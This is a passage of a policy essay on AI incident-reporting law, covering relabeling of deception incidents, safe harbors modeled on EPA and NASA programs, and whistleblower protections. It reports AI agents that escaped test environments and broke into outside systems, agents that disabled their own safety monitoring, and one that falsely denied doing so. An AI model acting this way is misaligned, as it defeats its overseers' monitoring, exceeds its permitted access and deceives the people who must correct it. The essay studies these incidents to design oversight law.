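People who would not have to file a report also describe the year's failures in different ways. Thallam blames faulty test environments and argues that years-old cybersecurity standards could have prevented the failures. The Attorney General similarly calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" because, according to the complaint, the testing environment was flawed and exploitable.

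Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers the company's four test intrusions. A misconfiguration had given the models internet access, but Anthropic still judged their behavior misaligned because they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. AISI treated its own July incident similarly. It improved its test security, on the principle that a test environment must prevent harm however the model behaves, and also investigated how alignment failures had contributed.

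These accounts are mostly compatible. A faulty environment explains how a model reached a real system, and misalignment explains what it did there. Thallam doesn't use the first explanation to argue against reporting, and suggests that Congress could set up an incident-reporting regime to prevent such failures. But an internal report that stops at "faulty test environment" doesn't describe any deception by the model, so a reviewer who reads only that report won't consider whether the deception category applies.

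The harsher description wouldn't have led to a report either, because Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four cases. If that finding is correct, the conduct didn't involve deceptive techniques, even though the company itself calls it misaligned, and leaving it out of the category is an honest reading of the law.

Two OpenAI cases are closer to the definition's boundary. ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and that one then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI thought this could be "benign" over-persistence, with the agents pushing too hard to finish their tasks, but admitted it had no satisfying explanation. If the benign account is right, the agents weren't trying to subvert anything, so their behavior doesn't meet the definition's purpose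 condition. The false denial is harder to explain as persistence, since it doesn't help finish a task that is already done.

OpenAI's description isn't relabeling in any useful sense, because the company published the denial alongside the mild explanation, and anybody can disagree with it. An internal file containing only the word "over-persistence" would be different. Other evidence can help distinguish a sincere label from a convenient one. If a company's researchers call a behavior deception in a paper while its incident team files the same behavior as a tool-use error, the company should have to explain the difference. A ticket's edit history can show whether the wording changed after a lawyer read it. Even with such evidence, a single case will often remain doubtful.

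### Relabeling in hospital billing

With enough cases, researchers can detect relabeling without knowing anyone's intent. Since 2008, Medicare, the US health insurance program for older people, has refused to pay hospitals extra for treating certain infections that patients catch in the hospital. It still pays extra if the patient arrived with the infection. The hospital itself records which it was, so one code on a claim can determine whether it gets the extra payment.

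Bastani, Goh and Bayati (2019), in *Evidence of Upcoding in Pay-for-Performance Programs*, looked for signs that hospitals were choosing the profitable code. Because some hospitals treat sicker patients, they compared states with stricter and weaker regulation of adverse event reporting, using statistical methods meant to separate the effect of regulation from differences between patients. Strict reporting rules for hospitals shouldn't change how many patients arrive with an infection, and if they improve care, they should reduce how many catch one in the hospital. Yet in the claims data, hospitals under stricter rules recorded more infections caught in the hospital and fewer present on admission. The most likely explanation is that hospitals under weaker rules were recording some infections caught in the hospital as present on admission.

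The researchers estimate, conservatively by their own account, that 18.5% of the paid claims for infections present on admission were really for infections caught in the hospital. That is more than 10,000 of roughly 60,000 claims a year, costing Medicare about $200 million. They allow that some of the miscoding was unintentional, so the estimate measures mislabeling rather than fraud. It can be hard to tell when an infection began, and a doctor who records the timing vaguely may never think about the bill.

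The 18.5% figure shouldn't be applied to AI developers, who aren't paid for each event they reclassify. The more useful result is that hospitals' labels seemed to depend on how strict the surrounding rules were. A state could look for a similar shift after January 2027. Suppose a developer's internal files classify 40 events as deception and 160 as tool-use errors in 2026, then 10 and 190 in 2027. The total is unchanged, so the state would need to find out why the mix shifted. Better training might explain it, and with a few developers and perhaps a few hundred events, a state couldn't rule that out as confidently as researchers can with tens of thousands of claims. The state also couldn't make the comparison unless developers kept records of the events they didn't report.

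### Remedies and what they cost

A drafter can close several of the loopholes by describing what the model did instead of what it was trying to do. The duty might apply when a model, without an instruction that expressly permits it, turns off, alters or evades a system that records or restricts its conduct, or puts false information into a record of its own conduct. This wording covers the invented agent, the forged transcripts and both of OpenAI's October cases without requiring anyone to establish a motive or a target. Conduct during a test would be exempt only if a test plan written beforehand named it. The developer would give its opinion on catastrophic risk in the report, but the duty to report would no longer depend on that opinion.

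Hoefer's account of the visa applications is a good example of such a description. The Anthropic model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of the form, but the copy failed to load, and the model found the real form on a live website and submitted it. An official can understand this without deciding whether the model was misaligned.

California's first attempt at an AI safety law, SB 1047, would have partly solved this problem, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. It covered models that acted autonomously without a user's request, and its definition didn't mention deception. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind both bills, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face breach. He may be right, but the bill also required that the event demonstrably increase the risk of a critical harm, so a developer could have made much the same argument about risk.

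Definitions that describe conduct produce more reports. If a developer's agents make a million runs a month and one run in 20,000 includes an act on the list, 50 events a month become reportable, most of them trivial. That could discourage searching. In the earlier calculation, a search was worth $0.3m to a developer that could report a finding for $2m. If there is also a 30% chance that the search turns up a minor event that isn't worth fixing, and that event costs another $2m to report, the search is worth −$0.3m and the developer doesn't run it. If the minor event can be reported on a form that costs $20,000 to complete, the search is still worth $0.294m. Arnold and Llerena propose using a wide definition for light reports and keeping the narrow categories for more onerous disclosures. A list of acts will also miss methods of deception that nobody has thought of, so the general category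 should stay as an alternative.

**Reporting first and classifying later** means that the developer sends a short notice of the facts as soon as they might fit the definition, and leaves any argument about labels until afterwards. This would have suited the Hugging Face breach, where the best evidence of deception took more than a month to reach the public. The drawback is that the state receives many notices that come to nothing, some of them wrong, and needs people who can tell which ones matter. The Carnegie Endowment's report on SB 53, to which Ziosi contributed, lists the sorting of incident information among the design choices California has to make early. Arnold and Llerena warn that reports that go no further than a state agency with limited authority impose the burden of reporting without most of the benefit. A developer may also worry that an early notice commits it to a description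 that it later has to withdraw. The law can therefore treat the notice as provisional.

**A log of decisions not to report** leaves the judgment with the developer but puts an employee's name on each decision. When an event meets a simple screening test, such as a model switching off a monitor or entering an outside system, but the developer doesn't report it, an employee records the facts, the reporting condition that the event didn't meet, the reason and the date. American makers of medical devices must already keep records of their deliberations on whether an event was reportable, including when they decided that it wasn't. Federal privacy rules for health records go further by presuming that an improper disclosure is a reportable breach unless the organization can show a low probability that the data was compromised.

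A log would give the state the list of incidents that California says it couldn't get from OpenAI. It would also show which reasons a developer relies on most. If 45 of 50 entries say that the incident didn't materially increase risk, either the model is fairly harmless or the condition excludes too many incidents, and an official can ask which. The state needn't read every entry. If a developer makes 600 entries a year and a tenth are wrong, a random sample of 20 has about an 88% chance of including at least one wrong entry.

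At an hour per entry, 50 entries a month take 50 hours of staff time, which a frontier developer can afford. The legal cost could be much larger, because each entry is a dated admission that the company knew about an event and chose not to report it, and plaintiffs' lawyers would seek every entry. Companies would probably respond by using standard phrases that their lawyers had approved, or by setting the screen so that fewer events pass it. The state should therefore write the screen itself, and the log should link each entry to the raw transcript.

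**Letting the regulator revise the definition** helps when developers adopt a description that the legislature didn't foresee. California's law does little of this. In the bill that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analyzed, the Department of Technology recommends annual updates to the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, but not to the definition of a critical safety incident. The department can only recommend changes, since amendments had removed the Attorney General's power to adjust by regulation which developers the law covers. Arnold and Llerena would give an agency narrow authority to make rules on which incidents developers must report.

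Such authority makes the duty less predictable for developers and would shift lobbying from the legislature to the agency. The agency might also use the authority to narrow the definition, since an office that publicly stressed how many incidents SB 53 isn't meant to cover might not want to receive more of them. As a simpler step, which may not need new rules, the agency could publish worked examples that show which condition an event did not meet and why. A published explanation of the Hugging Face decision would have shown every developer how California interprets "materially increased". It would also have shown them how to describe the next incident to avoid reporting it, so the agency would have to keep revising its examples as developers adapted.

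## Offering protection to developers who report

A developer that has searched for misbehavior, kept its records and read the definition honestly may still lose money by reporting. In the earlier calculation, a report cost $10m, and a safe harbor that cut this to $2m was enough to make the developer search again. The calculation did not cover how a government could remove the other $8m. A government can easily waive its own fines, but much of the cost of a report comes from other people.

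### What a report costs

Fines are the obvious cost of reporting, but they may be small for AI developers. The state AI laws don't make it an offense for a model to deceive its developer, so a developer that reports the deception on time owes no fine under them. Other laws can still apply, as California's suit against OpenAI shows. *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure* (Eastland, 2026) notes that the Federal Trade Commission raised the threat of legal action over unsafe AI products soon after the September accord.

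The cost of private lawsuits is harder to predict. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) explains that courts have set few precedents on who pays when an agent causes damage, or on how careful a developer has to be. The customer who deploys a model also shapes what it does, so the developer and the customer can each blame the other. A report can become evidence in such a case, just as an internal ticket can, so a cautious lawyer will treat it as dangerous even if the developer was barely at fault.

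Publicity can drive away a developer's customers, and rivals can learn from a detailed report how the developer trains or tests its models. Questions from officials may also delay a release for weeks. A safe harbor shouldn't shield developers from those questions altogether, since officials learn little from a report they can't ask about.

The following split of the $10m is invented.

| Cost of one report | Amount | How a government could remove it |
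|---|---|---|
| Fines for the conduct reported | $0.5m | an agency waives them |
| Private lawsuits | $4m | a legislature limits the suits or the use of the report in them |
| Publicity and lost customers | $2.5m | the agency keeps the report confidential |
| Rivals learning secrets | $1m | the agency keeps the report confidential |
| Officials' questions and a delayed release | $2m | it can't, if it wants to use the report |

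Suppose the chance of exposure is 30%, so that the developer reports what it finds. If an agency waives only the fines, a report still costs $9.5m and the search is worth −$0.45m. If the agency also keeps the report confidential, the report costs $6m and the search is worth −$0.1m. The developer starts searching only when it is also protected from lawsuits, which lowers the cost of a report to $2m and makes the search worth +$0.3m. A different split of these costs would give a different answer, and a company that fears a European fine of 3% of its turnover would care far more about the fines. But a drafter who copies a safe harbor from another industry should check which of these costs it was designed to remove.

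A legislature can reduce the lawsuit cost without taking away anybody's right to sue over the incident itself. Congress did this in a 2022 law on cyber incidents at companies that run critical infrastructure. Plaintiffs can't sue a company for submitting a required report, and they can't obtain the report, or drafts written only to prepare it, for use in court. They can still demand the server logs and question the engineers. Similarly, in a suit for damages after a plane crash, neither side can use the National Transportation Safety Board's accident report as evidence, though both can use the facts behind it.

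### The Audit Policy

Since 1995, EPA's Audit Policy has offered reduced penalties to companies that find, report and correct their own violations. EPA revised the policy in 2000. A typical penalty combines the money a company saved by breaking the rule with a further sum for the seriousness of the violation. A company that meets every condition of the policy doesn't pay the further sum. EPA also promises not to recommend criminal prosecution of the company, unless senior managers took part in the violation, condoned it or were willfully blind to it.

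The policy's nine conditions come to this:

- The company found the violation through an audit or a regular system for checking its own compliance.
- It was not already under a legal duty to do the monitoring that revealed the violation.
- It told EPA in writing within 21 days.
- It found and disclosed the violation before a regulator or plaintiff would probably have identified it.
- It corrects the violation, normally within 60 days, takes steps to prevent another and cooperates with EPA.
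- It has not had the same or a closely related violation at that facility in the past three years, or a pattern of them across its facilities in the past five.
- The violation did no serious actual harm, created no imminent and substantial danger, and broke no earlier order or settlement.

A company that meets all of these except the first gets a 75% reduction in the second part of the penalty. Suppose a violation carries $1m for seriousness and saved the company $200,000. If an inspector finds it, the company pays $1.2m. If the company finds it by accident and reports it, it pays $450,000. If the company finds it through a regular audit and reports it, it pays $200,000. The policy reduces the penalty for reporting and reduces it by a smaller further amount for having looked, which is close to what Pfaff and Sanchirico recommended in their theoretical work on self-auditing.

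The 21 days begin when any officer, employee or agent of the facility has an objectively reasonable basis for believing that a violation has, or may have, occurred. Both the objective standard and the list of people matter for an AI law. The standard prevents a company from gaining time by waiting for its lawyers to reach a conclusion, and the list specifies whose knowledge counts, which SB 53 leaves open.

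The second condition would do harm if an AI law copied it. EPA sees no reason to reward a company for monitoring it had to do anyway. But if a law requires developers to review a minimum share of their agent runs, that condition would deny protection for everything the review found. Developers would then face the full consequences of reporting in the cases the legislature most wanted to hear about. Developers who are required to look can still conceal what they find, so they need a reason to report it.

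The Audit Policy leaves most other consequences of disclosure in place. Neighbors can still sue over polluted water, and the public can generally learn of the disclosure. These consequences would matter more to an AI developer than to a chemical company with a missing permit, which may have little to fear besides the fine.

### The amnesty for late chemical reports

In 1991 EPA offered a temporary amnesty, called the Compliance Audit Program, to companies that had not reported chemical risks as section 8(e) required. Companies that joined had to search their files and hand over what they should have reported. They agreed in advance to pay $15,000 for each late study that involved effects on people and $6,000 for each of the others, up to a total of $1 million per company.

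The terms were generous compared with the maximum penalty at the time, which was $25,000 per violation per day. At that rate, one study reported a year late could in theory have cost a company $9.1 million. With the cap, a company holding 500 old animal studies would pay for about the first 167 and submit the rest at no charge. More than 100 companies took part, sending EPA more than 10,000 studies and reports and paying over $20 million.

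The number of reports is strong evidence that companies had withheld a great deal under a reporting duty in force since the 1970s, but it probably overstates how much of the material was important. Once a company had reached the cap, its lawyers had every reason to submit doubtful studies as well, to be safe. The program also missed some findings, including DuPont's on PFOA.

The amnesty led companies to search their existing records, but it neither required new tests nor rewarded companies that ran them. The equivalent for AI developers would be a search of stored logs and closed tickets. New York and Illinois could offer a similar amnesty when their reporting duties begin, covering incidents that developers already have on record. Such an amnesty works best if it is offered only once, because developers who expect another in three years have a reason to hold on to new findings until then.

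### NASA's aviation reports

On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to an airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting program in 1975 so that such warnings would reach everyone. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licenses, so NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over collecting the reports in 1976.

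A pilot, controller or mechanic fills out a form describing what went wrong. NASA's analysts may phone for more detail. They then remove the names and send back a dated strip from the form as proof that the person reported. NASA puts anonymized accounts in a public database and alerts the responsible organizations to hazards. The FAA may not use the reports for enforcement, except those about accidents or crimes, which NASA passes on to the authorities.

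If FAA learns of a violation some other way, it can still record it, but it waives the fine or suspension for somebody who reported to NASA. The conditions are strict:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the person was unfit to hold the license.
- FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years.
- The person sent the report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when they became aware of it or should have been.

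The last phrase denies protection to people who were slow to notice what anyone in their position would have noticed. The form is also short, and a pilot who suspects a mistake can send one without first finding out whether the FAA noticed the mistake. NASA receives roughly 100,000 reports in a typical year.

That success doesn't transfer easily to AI developers. A pilot who has flown at the wrong altitude usually knows it at once, but a developer has to search for misbehavior, and the NASA system offers little evidence about whether protection encourages searching. Removing names also hides a reporter better among hundreds of thousands of pilots than among a handful of companies. If a report without names describes an agent that broke into a health agency's statistics portal, many readers will guess whose agent it was. The FAA's separate program for airlines is closer to the developer's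 case. An airline avoids a civil penalty if it discloses an inadvertent violation before the FAA learns of it, stops the violation immediately and carries out a lasting fix.

The choice of who receives the reports may be the most useful thing to borrow. Wei and Heim, who compared reporting systems in several safety-critical industries, also treat the choice between a regulator and an agency without enforcement powers as a basic design question.

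| Cost of a report | Audit Policy | Section 8(e) amnesty | NASA reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fines | removes most | caps them | removes them for the violation, but not the finding |
| Private lawsuits | leaves them | leaves them | reduces them, because the report carries no name |
| Publicity | leaves it | leaves most of it | removes most |
| Rivals learning secrets | protects trade secrets that the company identifies | protects trade secrets that the company identifies | rarely an issue for an individual |

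Hoefer argues that AI harms will be easier to deal with if everyone works from a shared factual record, but a confidential report that stays in one agency's files doesn't add to that record. NASA avoids this problem by publishing the event without naming the person who reported it. A state could similarly publish the technical lesson of an incident, if it accepted that outsiders would sometimes identify the developer.

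### Whether protected companies looked harder

Researchers have studied EPA's Audit Policy for two decades, but mostly through the disclosures that companies made under it. EPA doesn't receive a record of every audit that a company ran or chose not to run, so a rise in disclosures can mean either that companies looked harder for violations or that they reported more of the violations they already knew about.

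In *Coerced Confessions*, Short and Toffel (2008) compared disclosures under the policy with the facilities' enforcement histories and the laws of their states. Facilities were more likely to disclose a violation if they had recently been through one of several kinds of enforcement. Penalty relief seems to have worked best on companies that had recently been reminded they could be penalized. This agrees with the earlier calculation, where a developer facing a 5% chance of exposure conceals what it finds unless reporting costs less than $4m.

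State environmental audit laws provided a rough test of whether protection increases reporting. Oregon passed the first in 1993, and more than twenty states followed. Some grant a privilege that keeps audit reports out of court, and some grant immunity from penalties for violations that the company discloses. Short and Toffel found that facilities with immunity were more likely to disclose. States that pass such laws may differ in other ways, but the finding is the best available sign that protection leads companies to report violations they would otherwise not report.

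The violations that companies disclose under the policy are often minor. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) compared these with violations that EPA found through ordinary enforcement. The typical disclosed violation was less serious and much more likely to be a failure to file or keep paperwork. In 2012, EPA's enforcement office planned to spend less on the program, partly because most disclosures fell outside its highest priorities.

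That result has two innocent explanations. The policy excludes violations that did serious harm, so the worst cases can appear in the data only as failed applications. Companies that audit regularly may also have fewer serious violations left to find. But the result is equally consistent with companies choosing not to report serious violations. A missing form is cheap to correct and embarrasses nobody, whereas an illegal discharge may lead neighbors to sue, and the policy doesn't protect against that. On this explanation, companies report a violation only when a fine is the main penalty they face. If that is right, a safe harbor for AI developers that waived only fines would bring in many trivial incidents and few serious ones.

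A company could also report a small violation to keep inspectors away from a large one. Stafford (2007), who recognizes this possibility in *Should You Turn Yourself In?*, found that American hazardous waste facilities that disclosed violations were less likely to be inspected afterwards. Facilities with poor records benefited more than those with good ones.

In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, Toffel and Short (2011) also found that regulators moved inspections away from companies that had disclosed. These companies went on to improve both their compliance and their environmental performance, so the regulators' trust was justified on average, though the average may hide differences between companies. In an earlier article, *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied facilities regulated under the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. They found that companies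 were more likely to keep their promises to police themselves if regulators watched them closely, and if they had promised without an explicit threat of sanctions. Companies with a history of poor compliance were less likely to follow through.

The second condition complicates the first study's finding that enforcement makes companies disclose, because a company that promises under a direct threat seems less likely to keep the promise. A regulator that wants both reports and lasting improvement may do better with frequent routine inspections than with warnings aimed at particular companies.

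Evans, Liu and Stafford (2011), in *Do Environmental Audits Improve Long-Term Compliance?*, came closest to directly observing companies investigate themselves. They studied audits by manufacturing facilities in Michigan and the facilities' later compliance with hazardous waste rules. Larger and more heavily regulated facilities were more likely to audit, and facilities with poor compliance records were less likely to. The audits had no significant effect on long-term compliance.

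This seems to conflict with Toffel and Short's result, possibly because the two groups of companies had done different things. A company that discloses under the Audit Policy has told its regulator about a specific violation and has to correct it, whereas one that audits may file the results away without acting on them. The difference could also come from the two sets of rules, or from the difficulty of detecting a modest effect in one state. For a drafter, the missing effect is less worrying than the fact that the facilities most in need of an audit were the least likely to run one, even in a state that offered immunity.

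Together, the studies support the claim that protection increases reporting, mostly of minor faults. They contain very little evidence that it makes companies search more for faults, though none of them rules that out. The amnesty shows that companies will at least search their files when reporting has few consequences for them. But a legislature that wants more searching should not count on a safe harbor alone.

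### Proposals for AI

Kolt and colleagues (2024) made an early case for safe harbors in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*. They wanted developers to share safety-critical information with government, other developers and independent experts, and saw legal protection as one way to make them willing to. They were writing before any of the state reporting duties existed, so they had to consider how to persuade developers to volunteer information. Now that California has a reporting duty and two other states will follow, the purpose of protection is to keep the duty from discouraging developers from investigating model misbehavior.

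GovAI's September 2026 brief called for pilots of safe harbors to encourage candid, early reporting, the sixth of its seven recommendations. A pilot is a sensible response to the environmental evidence if it also records what share of its agent runs each developer reviews. Without that figure, a rise in reports would be as hard to interpret as the disclosures under the Audit Policy.

At a White House meeting on November 12, officials of the Super Intelligence Force recommended that federal agencies ease their cyber liability policies so that AI companies would report critical incidents, according to Eastland. They urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for the next 12 months, and possibly longer, saying that older enforcement standards might discourage companies from sharing information. The account comes from a single unnamed administration official.

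EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), which summarizes a Reuters report, gives a different account of the same meeting. It describes a discussion of how operators of critical infrastructure, such as banks and energy companies, could disclose vulnerabilities and attacks without fearing legal consequences. These operators are potential victims of an AI agent, and the developer that built the agent needs a different kind of protection. Both discussions may have taken place, since the members also talked about standards for developers' own incident reports. Reuters described possible approaches, not an adopted rule, so a developer would be rash to rely on any of them for now.

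Even if agencies follow the advice, it removes only part of the cost of reporting. Federal agencies can't stop a state attorney general or a customer from suing, and in the hypothetical split above, waiving fines took only $0.5m off the $10m cost of a report. A 12-month limit is also short for a company deciding whether to build better monitoring. Suppose a monitoring system costs $3m, lasts three years and has a 10% chance each year of finding reportable misbehavior. If full protection lasts all three years and cuts the cost of a report to $2m, the findings are worth $1.3m a year, or $3.9m in total, which is more than the system costs. If protection ends after the first year, the findings are worth only $0.5m in each of the other two years. The total falls to $2.3m, and the company doesn't build the system. A short window works much better for a backlog of old findings, as it did in the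 chemical amnesty.

The federal Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 already protects companies from liability for certain kinds of monitoring and for sharing information about cyber threats, but it is due to expire on December 11, 2026, according to EconoTimes. The act would help a developer that shared the technical traces of an agent's intrusion. It was written for attacks on computer systems, so it would probably not cover a report that a model had deceived its developer's monitoring.

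### Whether protection excuses recklessness

The main objection to a safe harbor is that companies will take less care if they can escape the consequences of dangerous conduct by reporting it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has made a broader version of this argument. He told a House committee on September 15 that Congress should not give developers a "blank check on liability", because holding them liable for what they build is the best way to guarantee safety (FedScoop, *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*, 2026). A week later he said the government would not become a liability shield for them (Pringle, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*, 2026).

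Bessent was responding to other proposals. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked for a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations while companies worked out voluntary standards, and FedScoop reports that OpenAI had backed an Illinois bill to limit liability for harm caused by AI. Neither is a safe harbor for incident reports. Eastland calls the November advice a turnaround from the administration's earlier threats, and the tone had clearly changed. In October the same task force had warned that it would not tolerate "delayed notification". But an agency can waive its own penalties for a company that reports promptly and still leave the company liable to everyone it injures, as Bessent says he wants.

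The earlier calculation helps distinguish the two kinds of protection. If a model misbehaves and nobody searches, the developer loses $20.5m on average, from a 5% chance of a $400m loss and a $10m report after the harm. Under the safe harbor, it finds the misbehavior and loses $7m, spending $5m on the fix and $2m on the report. The critics are right that this makes misbehavior cheaper for the developer, which gives it somewhat less reason to prevent it. But most of the saving comes from removing the danger. A rule that capped the developer's $400m loss would also make misbehavior cheaper, but it would leave victims to bear the rest of the loss and give the developer less reason to search.

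The objection is stronger when a company knew of a danger and carried on, or never looked for one. A legislature can deny protection to such companies, but each exclusion has its own side effects.

The Audit Policy excludes violations that did serious actual harm. Applied to AI, this exclusion gives a developer another reason to find misbehavior early, while a report still costs $2m instead of $10m. But a developer that suspects its model contributed to an injury gets no protection for confirming it, so in those cases the law has to rely on victims and on the penalty for concealment. A narrower exclusion would keep the developer liable for the harm but still protect a prompt report from use as evidence.

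EPA excludes repeat failures from protection if they occur within three years, and FAA if they occur within five. An AI developer may make millions of agent runs a month, and the same fault can appear in many of them before anybody understands it. If a developer expects three similar findings and the law protects only the first, the reports would cost $2m, $10m and $10m. The average is about $7.3m, which is above the $5m at which searching stops paying. The exclusion should start only when the developer says it has fixed the fault, or when a deadline for fixing it has passed. A company would then keep its protection if it found twenty old cases in a single review, but lose it if it reported the same deception every month and changed nothing.

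A fixed deadline can remove a developer's incentive to report once it has passed. At a 5% chance of exposure, concealment costs $4m on average. A developer would report on day 21, when reporting costs $2m, but not on day 22, when the protection is gone and reporting costs $10m. If the developer instead lost $1m of protection for each week of delay, reporting a week late would cost $3m, which is still less than concealment. The deadline should run from when any employee has good reason to suspect an incident, as under the Audit Policy. Otherwise, the company will argue about the date.

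Excluding developers who had not searched answers the charge of recklessness most directly. If protection requires a minimum search, a developer can't ignore its logs for years and still qualify by confessing when a journalist calls. A complete exclusion would go too far, because companies sometimes discover things by accident and the state wants those reports too. Under the Audit Policy's proportions, an accidental finding would receive three-quarters of the $8m in protection. Reporting it would then cost $4m, the same as concealing it at a 5% chance of exposure. At any higher chance of exposure, reporting would cost less than concealment.

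Protection also has to depend on candor. Cruise filed its report within a day of the crash but left out that its car had dragged a pedestrian. A law that protected companies just for reporting quickly would have protected Cruise.

Conditions like EPA's would have divided the 2026 cases fairly sharply into those that qualified for protection and those that didn't. In the table, a message to the victims or the public counts as the report.

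| Incident | Found by the developer's own search, before others knew | Reported within 21 days | Protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude and three organizations | yes | yes, from 3 days | yes |
| Claude and the visa applications | yes | yes, in one to three weeks | yes |
| OpenAI and the Medicare portal | yes | no, at least 29 days | no |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | no, the victim had announced the attack | yes, 1 day | no |
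| Gemini and three companies | no, an outside tester gave notice | no public statement for about seven weeks | no |

The Hugging Face row is doubtful because the victim knew about the attack, but OpenAI disclosed whose agents were responsible. If a rule denied protection whenever the victim had noticed an attack, a developer in OpenAI's position would have no reason to come forward. The test should be whether anyone outside the developer already knew that its model was involved. OpenAI might still have lost protection on other grounds, because its staff had misjudged earlier warnings.

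## Protecting and rewarding employees who report

Protecting whistleblowers, insiders who disclose wrongdoing or danger, makes it riskier for a developer to conceal a finding, while a safe harbor reduces what the developer loses by reporting it. If 18 employees know of a concealed finding and each independently has a 2% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98^18, or about 30%. In the earlier calculation, a 30% chance was enough to make a developer report what it knew, but also enough to stop it from searching for misbehavior.

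An employee can also tell officials that the company rejected a proposal to search for model misbehavior. The rejection would not appear in any incident report, because the company found no incident.

The best example from 2026 is OpenAI. Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a shortened *New York Times* article, describes emails that two employees sent to top executives months before the Hugging Face breach. The employees worried that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said the company added no security measures. *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the *Times* report, says an OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company takes all safety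 concerns seriously and has internal channels for raising them.

These emails are closer to evidence of a decision not to look than anything in OpenAI's own account of its missed alerts, so neglect is a less complete explanation for the breach. But the executives gave the release date as their reason, so the emails are not evidence that a reporting duty discouraged anyone from monitoring.

OpenAI didn't mention the warnings in its August 31 reply to official questions from Casar, according to a congressional letter described in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026). The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped the test environment. Logs can prove that the signs existed, but proving whether the company ignored or missed them usually takes an employee's account or an email.

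### California's whistleblower rules

SB 53 gives its strongest protection to a "covered employee", someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Under the State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), a frontier developer may not punish such an employee for disclosing either of two things, or use a contract or policy to prevent the disclosure:

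- that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk;
- that the developer has broken SB 53's rules on safety frameworks, public statements or incident reports.

The employee needs reasonable cause to believe this, and may tell the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. Other employees depend on California's general whistleblower law, which protects them when they report violations of law, including violations of SB 53, but not dangers that break no law.

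An employee who sues must first show that the disclosure probably contributed to the punishment. The developer then has to prove by clear and convincing evidence, a much higher standard, that it would have done the same without the disclosure. A court can order temporary relief during the case, and it must consider whether the punishment would frighten other employees.

Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must update the employee who made a report every month and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter, except any who are accused in a report. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, counts this channel and the required notices of employees' rights as progress.

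Critics object most harshly to the limits on who qualifies. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. LawAI's legal analysis, *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, explains that neither SB 53 nor the general law covers contractors, although developers often use them to test models for dangerous behavior. Outside evaluators have no protection from retaliation either, so a developer could stop hiring a testing firm that had reported concerns to the state. It is also unclear how many of a developer's own staff are "covered". A court might include everyone who works on information security, or only a few members of the safety team.

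California's law protects an employee who reports a danger that breaks no law only if the danger comes from a catastrophic risk, defined as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. LawAI points out that a risk of 49 deaths apparently wouldn't qualify, whereas New York's general whistleblower law covers significant harm to one person. California's law doesn't expressly protect employees who go to the press, even in an emergency, and "federal authority" may not include members of Congress. The state can fine a company only $10,000 for retaliation, compared with up to $1 million for failing to report an incident, though the employee can also sue for damages.

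An employee may use the internal channel in good faith, but protection from retaliation requires reasonable cause. The law also doesn't forbid a company from trying to find out who sent an anonymous report.

These rules would give little help to the engineer in the first example, whose manager refused a scan of old logs. She doesn't know what the logs contain, so she would have trouble showing a specific danger, let alone a catastrophic one. If the developer is large and promised such scans in its published framework, the refusal breaks the law and any employee can report it. If the developer promised only to review logs "as appropriate", she probably has no violation to report. Her position would be much stronger if the scan had gone ahead and found reportable deception, and the company had hidden the result.

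### The federal bill and European protection

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would close several of these gaps. It would protect employees and contractors who report to Congress, a regulator or a manager. They could report a violation of federal law, a security lapse that might let someone steal AI technology, or a failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. The bill has no 50-person threshold. An employee who wins a retaliation case could get the job back with double back pay, and companies couldn't make staff sign these rights away. The bill offers no cash reward for reporting.

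Congress had not passed the bill by August 2026, when *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) urged lawmakers to expand the current proposals. There is no sign that the bill has passed since, and it will lapse if it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027. The paper describes Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024 and risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. The law offered him little protection, but OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

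Insiders have influenced Congress without a whistleblower statute. LaCasse reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that an Anthropic researcher's resignation was a large part of what led senators from both parties to negotiate an AI safety bill.

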